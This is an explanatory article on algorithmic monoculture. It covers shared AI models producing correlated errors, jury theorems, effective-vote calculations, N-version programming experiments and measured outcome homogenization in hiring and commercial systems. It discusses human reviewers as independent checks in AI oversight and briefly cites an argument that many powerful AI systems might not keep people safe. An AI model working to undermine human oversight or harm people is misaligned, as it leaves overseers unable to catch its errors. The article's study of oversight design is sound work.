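# Algorithmic monoculture and human judgement as a source of uncorrelated errors

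## What algorithmic monoculture is, and the argument for independent human judgement

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, or on algorithms built from the same parts. For example, employers may screen applicants with one vendor's software, or banks may train their credit models on the same records. Computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers mostly use the term to warn that decisions that look separate may go wrong together. A common response is to keep people involved in the decisions, because people make different mistakes from machines.

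Kyle Behm's job search illustrates the worry about algorithmic monoculture. Employer after employer rejected him, and he eventually learned that all of them used the same hiring test, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition. Cathy O'Neil told his story in her 2016 book *Weapons of Math Destruction*, and Hedden and Raghavan (2026) retell it in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, make the general point that applying to many providers seems to give someone many chances at an opportunity, but that these come closer to a single chance if the providers' models misjudge nearly the same people.

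If each employer had left the first reading of his application to its own manager, some of those managers might have held Behm's condition against him too, but the hope is that not all of them would have.

### Three things the name covers

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, use the term for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. Behm's case fits this definition exactly, and a market with a few dominant vendors comes close. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, pointed to such a market in hiring, where 700 companies, including more than 30 per cent of the Fortune 100, relied on the vendor HireVue.

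Bommasani and colleagues also widened the term to include different systems that share components, such as training data or a foundation model (a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks). Two banks that build their credit models separately can still refuse the same people because both models learned from the same history. Systems can overlap to different degrees. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on AI that writes, defends and attacks software, lists what two systems may have in common: training data, model lineage, the vendor's training procedure, the surrounding tools and prompts, the method of checking, and the standard used for the check. Changing vendor removes only part of that overlap, since vendors typically train on much of the same public data.

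The term is now also used for systems that different developers built separately but that behave alike. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) cite a growing body of work reporting strikingly similar responses from separately trained models, in text and image generation as well as in decisions. They mention pricing as an area of possible harm, since firms that independently adopt similar pricing algorithms may unintentionally keep prices high. These cases are hard to distinguish from those involving shared components, because developers who have had no contact may still have collected much of the same data from the internet.

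The remedy depends on which of these a market has. If every employer uses the same test, introducing another vendor's test ends the monoculture. If both vendors trained on the same data, the switch may change little, though a list of what went into each test would show why. If separately built systems have come to behave alike, only a case-by-case comparison of their answers can show it, since the similarity doesn't appear in any contract or list of components. The opposite of monoculture, in which different decision-makers rely on different algorithms or judges, is called polyculture.

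### The comparison with crops

The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where one pathogen can ruin the whole harvest of a farmer who plants a single crop. Planting several crops would probably save some of them. Computer security researchers adopted the comparison early to describe networks in which every machine runs the same software. The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, whom Kleinberg and Raghavan quote, later likened the converging methods of credit assessment that failed in the financial crisis to monocultural farming.

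Hedden and Raghavan warn that a quick analogy with agriculture should not convince anyone that algorithmic monoculture is bad. One weakness of the analogy is that it suggests monoculture is harmless, or even beneficial, until an outside shock such as a pathogen arrives. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that monoculture can do harm without any shock. In their model of two firms hiring from one pool, each firm can gain by switching to a shared, more accurate ranking, yet the two together can end up with worse hires than if both had kept their own judgement.

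The analogy with farming is also weak because a blighted field feeds nobody, whereas a job that one applicant misses usually goes to another. Hedden and Raghavan point out that with a fixed number of jobs and candidates, monoculture and polyculture leave the same number of people without work, though probably not the same people. This objection is strong for jobs and university places but much weaker for medical diagnosis, where no other patient gains when every reader of a scan misses a tumour.

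### Homogenized outcomes, correlated errors and independence

Outcome homogenization means that the same people get the same result, usually a bad one, from many decision-makers more often than separate decisions would produce. The extreme case is systemic rejection, in which every decision-maker a person applies to rejects them. Bommasani and colleagues call this systemic failure, and they measure homogenization by dividing its observed rate by the rate expected if the rejections were independent. Suppose three employers each reject one in five applicants. If their rejections were independent, 8 in 1,000 applicants would be rejected by all three. If 40 in 1,000 are rejected by all three, the ratio is 5. If the employers all use the same test with the same cut-off, the figure is 200 in 1,000 and the ratio is 25.

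A homogeneous outcome can be correct. For example, every law firm will rightly reject would-be lawyers who have not passed the bar exam. Homogeneous outcomes can also arise without an algorithm. Bommasani and colleagues note that hiring managers with the same needs or prejudices often agreed on whom to exclude.

Correlated errors, a narrower concept, are errors that judges make on the same cases more often than chance would produce, given how often each judge errs. Counting them requires knowing the right answers, which is seldom possible in hiring because people disagree about who deserved the job. In forecasting, the outcomes become known, so *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tests the monoculture worry on probability forecasts.

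Cohen and colleagues explain that such errors can arise without any malfunction when the training data happen to omit a small group of well-qualified people. For example, if the group makes up one person in 1,000 and several lenders train their models on the same 1,000 randomly drawn records, there is about a 37 per cent chance that the records include nobody from the group. The records then contain no evidence that these people are creditworthy, and all the models may refuse the same applicant while each model's overall accuracy stays high. Retraining the models on the same records would not help, because only new data could include people from the group.

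Two judges are independent when one being wrong on a case does not change the probability that the other is wrong on it. This definition leaves open whether to allow for how hard the cases are. Suppose each judge is right 80 per cent of the time. If they are independent, both are wrong on 4 per cent of cases. Now suppose that half the cases are easy and each judge gets 98 per cent of them right, while the other half are hard and each gets only 62 per cent right. Each judge is still right 80 per cent of the time overall, but both are wrong on about 7 per cent of cases, even if they have nothing in common beyond facing the same cases. Their errors are independent only after allowing for difficulty.

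Shared errors can usefully be counted with or without adjusting for the difficulty of the cases. A hospital that wants to know how often its two readers will miss the same tumour needs the unadjusted figure, because a missed tumour harms the patient however difficult the scan was. Someone who suspects that the two readers share a defect needs the figure adjusted for difficulty, which is harder to estimate reliably. Jo and colleagues found that much of the apparent excess agreement among language models disappears after this adjustment, but they had to infer difficulty from which questions the models got wrong, so a blind spot common to all the models can be mistaken for a hard question.

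### The argument in six premises

People may supply independent judgement in two positions. They may be separate decision-makers, as when each employer's manager reads the applications afresh, and then the benefit is that an applicant whom one manager misjudges has a real chance with the next. Or they may check an AI system's work, as a programmer does who reviews code that a model wrote, and then the benefit is that they catch what the system missed. In both positions the benefit depends on their going wrong in different places from the machine. The case for protecting human judgement on this ground rests on six premises:

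1. Decisions that rest on shared or similar models fail together.
2. Failing together is worse than failing separately.
3. People's errors overlap less with AI errors than AI errors overlap with one another.
4. That stays true when people work with AI.
5. Such a judgement still improves results when the AI is the more accurate of the two.
6. No set of AI systems could supply the same independence.

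Premises 1 and 2 describe a harm, but someone could accept both and still think that people are no remedy. The case for people as a remedy starts with premise 3, which is only a comparison and doesn't require people to be independent of AI systems or of each other. Ghanem grants that programmers who learned from the same textbooks make correlated mistakes, and expects only that a human reviewer's errors will overlap less with a model's than another model's would. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, build on the same idea when they ask whether combining human and AI judgements could allow better oversight of AI systems than either alone.

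The argument needs a separate premise about how people work with AI, because a person's errors can stop differing from the model's without any change in the person. A reviewer who assesses a piece of code before reading the model's verdict brings a separate judgement, but the same reviewer may bring very little if they read the verdict first. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for people's tendency to accept a machine's answer when their own information should lead them to reject it. Ghanem therefore treats independence as a property of the person and machine together, which depends partly on how an organisation arranges the review.

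A person who makes different errors from a more accurate AI system is not necessarily worth consulting alongside it. A coin toss's errors are unrelated to those of any AI system, yet no hospital would use a coin to overrule a good diagnostic model. Premise 5 is therefore that some way of using the person's answer must correct more errors than it introduces. Success is usually called complementarity, meaning that a human and an AI together do better than either would alone.

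If premises 1 to 5 are all true, an institution that now relies on one model, or on a family of similar models, has a good reason to keep people involved in its decisions. That reason may not last, because premises 3 to 5 compare people with the AI systems now in use, and the comparison can change. For example, a hospital might have a radiologist reread scans that a model has already read, because the radiologist catches some of what the model misses. If a new model comes out that is more accurate than the radiologist and whose errors overlap even less with the first model's, premises 1 to 5 favour using the new model as the second reader instead. They support having a second reader who errs differently, whether or not that reader is human.

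Ghanem says the strongest objection to his own argument is that the danger of shared failure shows a need for independent checks, but not that those checks must be human. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence could design AI minds far more diverse than human ones.

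Only premise 6 closes that gap and so can turn a temporary reason for consulting people into a lasting one. It is also by far the most ambitious of the six, because it covers every set of AI systems that anyone might build, and one counterexample would refute it. It may well hold for some kinds of decision and fail for others. Even where it holds, it does not by itself give a lasting reason to consult people. If AI systems never matched the particular way in which people differ from machines, they could still become so accurate that consulting a person introduced more errors than it removed. Premise 5 would then be false, and this reason for consulting people would be gone even though their independence was still unique.

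### Instrumental grounds and valuing people for their own sake

All six premises concern what human judgement does, so they offer an instrumental reason to protect it, which lapses if something else does the same thing equally well. Coal miners used to take canaries underground because the birds collapsed from carbon monoxide before the men did. This was an excellent reason to keep canaries until mines had reliable electronic detectors. Anyone who thought a canary's life was worth protecting in itself still had a reason to protect it after that.

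Both kinds of reason appear in hiring. An applicant may want a human to read the application because a human might say yes where the software said no. This reason is instrumental, and a second piece of software with different blind spots might serve just as well. An applicant may also feel that people whose livelihoods are at stake are owed a person's attention, whatever the result. Data on overlapping errors can neither support nor undermine the view that human consideration is an intrinsic good. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge this view, but they doubt that being read by a human does most applicants much good unless it changes who gets the job.

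Valuing people for their own sake is broader still, and it does not automatically favour human judgement. Someone who cares about patients for their own sake may want the most accurate diagnosis available, even if no doctor is involved. If machines could supply all the independent judgement anyone needs, the people whose judgement was no longer necessary would be worth no less, but their protection would have to rest on something other than their usefulness. Yudkowsky and Soares draw that conclusion for a world of many powerful AI systems in *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, another page of their supplement. They argue that variety among the systems would not keep people safe, and that free and healthy people would last only if at least some of the systems specifically wanted them to.

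## How shared errors reduce the value of many judges

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for consulting several judges goes back to 1785, when the French mathematician and philosopher the Marquis de Condorcet published the first jury theorem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, it concerns a group that chooses between two options, such as guilty or innocent, by majority vote. It assumes that the voters are competent, meaning that each is right more than half the time, and that they are independent. Under those assumptions, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and a large enough group is almost certain to be right.

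Suppose each judge is right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent. All three members of a panel are right on 34.3 per cent of cases (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) and exactly two are right on another 44.1 per cent, so the majority is right on 78.4 per cent. The same calculation gives 83.7 per cent for five judges and 90.1 per cent for nine. Accuracy rises because the judges often err on different cases, so although each is wrong on three cases in ten, five or more of the nine are seldom wrong on the same case.

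Competence matters just as much. If each of nine independent judges were right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority vote would be right about 27 per cent of the time, which is worse than relying on a single judge.

If the nine judges are copies of one another, the majority is right 70 per cent of the time, as often as any one of them. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) write that independence is "notoriously violated" among voters, and they blame the assumption of independence for the theorem's misleading conclusion that large crowds are infallible. They prove a more modest theorem, in which large crowds are fallible but still do better than small groups. How much better depends on how much the errors overlap, and a short calculation can measure this.

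### Counting effective votes

Give each judge an error score on every case, 1 if the judge is wrong and 0 if the judge is right. The average score of a panel on a case is then the share of the panel that is wrong. Three symbols describe the panel:

- n is the number of judges.
- σ² is the variance of one judge's score, which measures how widely the score varies around its own average from case to case. For a judge who is wrong with probability p it equals p(1 − p), so a judge who is wrong 30 per cent of the time has a variance of 0.21.
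- ρ is the correlation between the scores of any two judges. For right-or-wrong records like these it is the phi coefficient, which is 0 when there is no linear relation and 1 when the records are identical.

The variance of a sum is the sum of the separate variances plus the covariance of every pair, with each pair counted in both orders. There are n variances of σ² each and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ² each. Turning the sum into an average means dividing by n, which divides the variance by n²:

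variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

The term (1 − ρ)/n shrinks towards zero as judges join the panel. The other term, ρ, stays where it is however many join.

A panel of m independent judges would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting this equal to the variance of the correlated panel and solving for m gives the effective number of votes, meaning the number of independent judges who would be worth as much as the panel:

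effective number of votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, this number approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. If the correlations differ from pair to pair but the judges are equally accurate, the average correlation can be used for ρ.

| Correlation ρ | 3 judges | 9 judges | 100 judges | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 5 |
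| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The formula comes from survey statistics, where people from the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers. Kohli (2026) applied it in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* to nine AI models. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes.

A majority vote goes wrong when more than half the judges are wrong, and how often this happens depends on the variance of the share of wrong judges. If every judge is wrong 30 per cent of the time, that share averages 30 per cent for a panel of any size. With nine independent judges, its standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 15 percentage points, so wrong majorities are unusual. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the standard deviation rises to about 37 points and wrong majorities become common.

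The correlation ρ does not fully determine how often a majority of nine judges is wrong. It describes judges two at a time, while the majority is wrong when five or more err on the same case. A correlation of 0.6 could arise, for example, if all nine judges give the same answer on 60 per cent of cases and judge independently on the rest. If each judge is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is then right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for fully independent judges. Other patterns with the same correlation give somewhat different figures.

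The effective number also depends on the panel's task, so any report of the number should name the task. Li, Yu and Li (2026) found in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* that 32 AI judges came to only about two votes by the formula above. The same panel was worth between 2.3 and 3.8 independently drawn human answers when the aim was to estimate how people's answers would divide among the options.

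### Whether a tenth judge should be another AI or a human

Suppose that an organisation consults nine equally accurate AI systems, and that each pair's errors have a correlation of 0.6. The error of their average has a variance of (1 + 8 × 0.6)/9, or 0.644 times that of a single system. Adding a tenth such system lowers this to 0.640, and adding a thousand more would not bring it below 0.6.

Now suppose that the tenth judge is a human who is exactly as accurate as each AI system but whose errors have a correlation of only 0.4 with each of theirs. Give the human's answer a weight of w and the average of the nine AI answers a weight of 1 − w. Measured in units of one judge's variance, the variance of the combination is

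w² + 0.644(1 − w)² + 2 × 0.4 × w(1 − w)

The last term contains the covariance between the human and the AI average, which is 0.4 because it is the average of nine covariances of 0.4. The variance is lowest, at about 0.574, when w is about 0.29. Adding the human lowers the variance by 0.071, roughly sixteen times as much as adding the tenth AI system did, and takes it below the level that any number of extra AI systems could reach.

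The human gets this much weight because the nine AI systems largely repeat one another. The best weight for each AI system is about 0.08. If the organisation gave all ten judges an equal weight of 0.1, the variance would be 0.604. That is still lower than with a tenth AI system in place of the human, but it loses more than two-fifths of the reduction in variance that the human could provide. An organisation needs some knowledge of the correlations to find the best weights, and it won't have that if it has never compared its judges' errors.

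The benefit depends heavily on how correlated the human's errors are with the AI systems' errors. At a correlation of 0.6, adding the human reduces the variance exactly as much as adding a tenth AI system. The lowest achievable variance is 0.612 at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.392 if the human's errors are uncorrelated with the others'. The example also assumes that the human is as accurate as the AI systems. A less accurate human would get a smaller weight, possibly zero.

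A new AI system with the same accuracy and the same correlation of 0.4 would lower the variance by as much as the human tenth judge does.

### Programs written separately that fail together

Software engineers have long relied on independent errors and been disappointed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the output that most of them produce. Simpler designs use two versions and switch to a safe state when their outputs differ. The Airbus A310 uses two versions for its slats and flaps, and on a Swedish railway system around Gothenburg the signals turn red if the two programs' outputs differ. Because writing several versions was expensive, the method was mostly confined to safety-critical systems, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026)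 reports that people are experimenting with it again now that AI can write programs cheaply.

The method was appealing because the probabilities of independent failures multiply. If two programs each fail on one input in a thousand and their failures are independent, both fail on only one input in a million. Engineers commonly assumed that programs written by teams working independently would fail independently.

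Knight and Leveson tested this directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, the same specification for part of an anti-missile system. Each program had to read simulated radar data, check 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that a common set would not weed out the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

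Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, there would have been only about 126 such cases. On two cases, eight programs failed.

One program from Irvine failed on 97 cases, and a program from Virginia failed on 94 of the same 97. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been well below one. Yet the phi coefficient for this pair is only about 0.2, because the Virginia program also failed on some 2,200 cases that the Irvine program handled correctly. When one judge errs much more often than another, the correlation between their errors can therefore be low even if the first judge would catch almost none of the second's errors.

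Knight and Leveson traced the failures to faults in the code and found that about half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. For example, four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles themselves. That is true in exact arithmetic but fails in borderline cases on a computer that rounds its numbers. When checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one programmer remembered that the angle between them could be zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Neither mistake came from the specification. When Knight and Leveson asked the programmers which parts of the problem had been hardest, their answers were surprisingly similar.

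The experiment used student programmers and one small problem, and Knight and Leveson say that the result may not extend to other programs. Experience did not seem to prevent shared faults, however. The participant with the most experience of this kind of programming, who had worked at two major American laboratories, made several faults that others also made.

Using several versions still improved reliability. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, note that majority votes among every possible trio of the 27 programs were on average about ten times as reliable as the single programs. If the programs had failed independently, the trios would have been several hundred times as reliable. Reliability also varied widely among the trios, and some were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

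### How difficult cases produce shared failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed how programs can fail together even when their programmers have no contact and no shared training. Their explanation is that some inputs are harder than others. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, gives the example of aircraft control software, for which landing in severe wind shear is harder than level flight in good weather. If one program has just failed, the input was probably a hard one, so a second program is more likely than usual to fail on it too.

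Eckhardt and Lee's model makes this precise. For each input x, let θ(x) be the difficulty of x, defined as the share of all the programs that programmers might write for the task that would fail on x. Draw two programs at random and independently. On a particular input x, they both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x), since nothing connects them. To find how often they both fail in use, average this over all the inputs, counting common inputs more heavily than rare ones. Writing E for that average and Var for the variance across inputs:

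chance that one program fails = E[θ]

chance that both fail = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The chance that both programs fail is thus the mean of the squared difficulty. If their failures were independent, it would be the square of the mean difficulty. The first figure exceeds the second by the variance of the difficulty, which cannot be negative. The two programs fail independently only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee think unlikely in most applications. Neither a low failure rate nor keeping the teams apart makes the programs' failures independent.

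The same reasoning applies to AI systems. Suppose a hospital sees two equally common kinds of scan, and AI systems of a certain type are wrong on 2 per cent of one kind and 18 per cent of the other. Each system is wrong on 10 per cent of scans overall, so if two systems' errors were independent across all scans, both would be wrong on 1 per cent. If their errors are independent only within each kind of scan, both are wrong on 0.04 per cent of the easier scans (0.02 × 0.02) and 3.24 per cent of the harder ones (0.18 × 0.18), which averages 1.64 per cent. The hospital then sees 64 per cent more joint failures than it would if the errors were independent across all scans.

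In this model, the correlation between two judges' errors is Var(θ) divided by p(1 − p), where p is the average error rate. In the hospital example, that is 0.0064/0.09, or about 0.07. The ceiling on the effective number of votes is therefore high, at about 14, but even a slight correlation can multiply the number of joint failures when errors are rare, because independent judges would hardly ever fail together.

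Uneven difficulty also raises the number of judges needed for a given level of safety. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, each program fails on average on one input in 5,000, and the designers want a majority vote that fails less than once in a billion. Five programs would be enough if their failures were independent, but the spread of difficulty assumed in the example raises the number to 17.

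Adding judges can make a majority vote less reliable if there are cases that most judges get wrong. On a case where each judge has a 60 per cent chance of being wrong, a majority of three is wrong 65 per cent of the time and a majority of nine 73 per cent of the time. Condorcet's theorem works in reverse on such cases, though extra judges still help on the others. Eckhardt and Lee give examples in which reliability improves up to a certain number of programs and then declines. They also prove that if no input causes more than half of all possible programs to fail, a majority vote is on average at least as reliable as a single program.

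### Judges with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee's programs all come from one population, so that an input that is hard for one is hard for all. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to two populations that find different inputs hard. In software these might be programs that two teams write in different languages and test by different methods, because a manager has told them to. Let θ_A(x) be the difficulty of input x for programs that come from method A, and θ_B(x) its difficulty for programs that come from method B. Then

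chance that both fail = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

where Cov is the covariance of the two difficulties across inputs. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the two programs fail together less often than independent programs would.

The second reader in the hospital example could instead be a human with the reverse pattern of errors, who is wrong on 18 per cent of the scans that are easy for AI systems and 2 per cent of those that are hard for them. This human is wrong on 10 per cent of scans overall, the same as each AI system. On either kind of scan, the probability that both readers are wrong is 0.02 × 0.18, or 0.36 per cent. Replacing one of the two AI systems with this human therefore reduces joint failures by more than three-quarters, from 1.64 per cent of scans to 0.36 per cent.

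Such a perfect reversal is unlikely in practice. Littlewood expects negatively correlated failures to be very rare. Littlewood and colleagues report a positive correlation in the data from Knight and Leveson's programs. They also report that the one negative example came from a rather contrived experiment in which researchers had planted errors in programs.

A mixed pair can be the better choice even without a reversal. The square of θ_A − θ_B is never negative, so its average is not negative either, and multiplying it out gives

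E[θ_A θ_B] ≤ ½ (E[θ_A²] + E[θ_B²])

The left side is how often one judge of each type fail together. The right side is the average of how often two judges of type A fail together and how often two judges of type B do. Suppose two AI systems fail together as often as two humans. Then one AI system and one human will fail together no more often than either pair, and less often if the two types find some cases unequally hard. This is the most general mathematical argument for mixing people with AI systems, and it requires only that they differ. If one type of pair is much worse than the other, the mixed pair may fail together more often than the better pair.

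The argument also applies only when one correct judge is enough, for example where either reader can send a patient for further tests. This catches more tumours but also passes on both readers' false alarms. The guarantee does not hold for a majority vote among three judges. Littlewood and colleagues point out that one can construct cases where three judges of different types do worse together than three of the same type, even though all the judges are equally accurate.

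### Independence on a particular set of cases

In these models, independence is a property of a pair of judges and a set of cases, though people often describe a single judge as independent. The human and the AI system in the hospital example are exactly independent if the hospital handles only one of the two kinds of scan, since each then has a fixed error rate and nothing else links their errors. When the hospital handles both kinds, the two misread the same scan less often than independent readers would.

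Adding a third kind of scan can reverse the relation again, so that the readers fail together more often than independence would predict. Suppose that one scan in ten is badly blurred and that each reader gets half of the blurred ones wrong, while the rest divide evenly between the original two kinds. Each reader is now wrong on 14 per cent of scans. If their errors were independent, they would fail together on about 2.0 per cent, but they do so on about 2.8 per cent. Neither reader has changed, and they still have opposite weaknesses on nine scans out of ten, but the blurred scans now account for most of their joint failures.

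Using a human judge does not guarantee a low correlation either. If a person found the same scans hard as the AI systems do, and to the same degree, the hospital would have joint failures on 1.64 per cent of scans, the same as with another AI system. Knight and Leveson's programmers were all human and worked separately at two universities, yet their programs failed together about ten times as often as they would have if their failures had been independent.

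For this reason, Littlewood and colleagues conclude that engineers must measure the dependence between two versions rather than assume it. Measurement takes many cases when failures are rare. In 1,000 scans, a hospital would expect about 4 joint failures from the human and AI pair with opposite weaknesses, 10 from an independent pair and 16 from two similar AI systems, and chance could easily hide the difference between the last two. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that testers must see about 4,600 cases in a row without a failure to be 99 per cent confident that a system fails on no more than one case in 1,000. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that aircraft controls require. Even a large test supports conclusions only about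 the mix of cases tested, so a hospital that starts to receive more blurred scans would have to measure its two readers again.

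## Outcome homogenization and where it has been measured

Researchers have to measure whether shared systems give the same people the same bad results, because they can't infer it from what the systems have in common. They have trained models on shared data and counted the failures, compared commercial systems on cases with known answers, and followed job applicants through one vendor's tests. The study of job applicants is the most important because it covers real decisions about millions of people, but nobody knows which of those decisions were right.

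### Observed failures divided by expected failures

Bommasani and colleagues divide the observed rate of failing everywhere by the rate expected if decisions were independent. If f₁ is the share of people who fail with the first of k decision-makers, f₂ the share who fail with the second, and so on, then

homogenization = share who fail with all k / (f₁ × f₂ × … × f_k)

A value of 1 means that as many people fail everywhere as independence predicts, and a higher value means that more do.

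The table follows eight applicants through two job markets. In each market, three firms consider everyone, and each firm rejects four of the eight.

| Applicant | Separate tests: firm 1 | firm 2 | firm 3 | One vendor's tests: firm 1 | firm 2 | firm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Ben | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Cai | no | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Dee | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
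| Eli | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Fay | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Gus | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Hal | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

If the firms' rejections were independent, one in eight applicants (½ × ½ × ½) would be expected to be rejected by all three firms. With separate tests, only Ana is rejected by all three, so the measure is 1. With one vendor's tests, Ana, Ben and Cai are all rejected by all three, so the measure is 3/8 divided by 1/8, or 3. In both markets each firm rejects half its applicants, for a total of 12 rejections, so no firm could discover the difference from its own records.

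The measure can be very high even when few people are rejected by every firm, because its highest possible value rises as failure becomes rarer. If the three firms always rejected the same half of the applicants, the measure would be 4. If they always rejected the same 2 per cent, it would be 2,500.

The measure counts rejections as well as wrong answers, so a high value does not by itself show shared error. It also does not adjust for some cases being harder than others, so it can exceed 1 even when the decision-makers have nothing in common, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

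### Experiments with shared data and shared models

In 2022 Bommasani and colleagues tested whether sharing components raises this measure. They trained models to predict several things about the same person. Using US census survey records, for example, one model predicted whether someone had a job, another whether they had health insurance, and a third how their income compared with the poverty line. In one version, they trained all the models on the same people's records, and in the other, they trained each model on a separate random sample from the same source.

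Sharing the records generally made it more common for all the models to be wrong about the same person, although in some runs the separate batches produced as much homogenization or more. The models' individual error rates were almost identical in the two versions, so a test of each model's accuracy would have missed the effect. An audit by race might also have missed it, because in the census data the homogenization measure was clearly above 1 for individuals but close to 1 for racial groups.

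Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects on homogenization. Bommasani and colleagues built pairs of systems for photographs of celebrities, one to detect earrings and the other to detect necklaces. Systems trained from scratch showed the most homogenization, although the researchers had expected them to show the least. They suspect that these systems picked up quirks of the celebrity photographs, which the other systems avoided with the help of the much broader training of CLIP, the image model they were built on. As expected, systems that used CLIP unchanged beneath a simple final layer showed more homogenization than systems that retrained all of CLIP for each task.

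Their tests on text classification also found the most homogenization when the foundation model stayed unchanged. But a method that altered fewer than one in a thousand of the model's parameters produced about as much homogenization as retraining all of them, so the number of shared parameters was a poor predictor of homogenization.

All these models are tiny by current standards, and the experiments simulate one person facing several kinds of decision rather than one person applying to several rival employers. The experiments still show that sharing training data can by itself cause joint failures, and that removing a shared component can make the problem worse if each developer then has to rely on a narrower set of data.

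### Commercial systems that fail on the same cases

In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) studied commercial systems. They used a 2020–2022 audit of services from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Baidu and Face++ on 11 datasets. Each dataset had known answers and predictions from three competing services. The table shows six of the 11, with expected rates and ratios calculated from the paper's error rates.

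| Task (dataset) | Error rates of the three services | All three wrong | Expected if independent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion in faces (AFNET) | 27.7%, 31.7%, 35.9% | 17.8% | 3.2% | 5.6 |
| Spoken digits (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 12.9% | 2.7% | 4.9 |
| Spoken commands (FLUENT) | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 1.0% | 0.004% | about 260 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 4.3% | 1.4% | 3.0 |
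| Shopping reviews (SHOP) | 7.8%, 9.5%, 12.2% | 3.9% | 0.09% | 43 |
| Takeaway reviews (WAIMAI) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 6.5% | 0.3% | 22 |

The ratio is about 3 or more on all 11 datasets. In most of them, when the most accurate service got a case wrong, both of the others also got it wrong about half the time, leaving the user with no service that worked.

Better models did little to help these users. When a service improved from one year to the next, cases that both its competitors got wrong made up 27 per cent of the errors it could have corrected but only 10 per cent of those it did correct. Amazon's error rate on the takeaway reviews fell by 2.5 percentage points between 2020 and 2021, but the number of reviews that all three services got wrong did not fall, because Amazon's new version corrected 78 of them and added 78 others.

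Toups and colleagues could not say how much the services had in common, because the companies did not disclose how they had built them. The services may also fail together because some cases are hard for all of them, and the evidence for this is mixed. In one set of photographs of faces, ten people had labelled the emotion in each picture. Even on pictures where all ten agreed, the three services failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The ratio of actual to expected joint failures was highest on these clear pictures, but the difference in percentage points was largest on the ambiguous ones. Toups and colleagues also calculated that, for difficulty alone to explain the joint failures, about a quarter of the cases would have to be some 3.5 times as hard as the average. They regard that as rather extreme and conclude that difficulty explains part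 of the pattern.

They also compared two AI models with two dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions, which biopsies had shown to be malignant or benign. The dermatologists' results were more homogeneous than the models'. Two doctors are too few to support a general conclusion, but the result is a reason not to assume that different people will make different errors. The models, however, failed together on the darkest skin 8.2 percentage points more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and on the lightest skin 1.5 points less often. The overlap between the dermatologists' errors did not vary significantly with skin colour.

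### One vendor's tests at 156 employers

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues study decisions that affected real job applicants. The vendor pymetrics, which tests applicants with online games, gave the researchers records of about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people. The applications went to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

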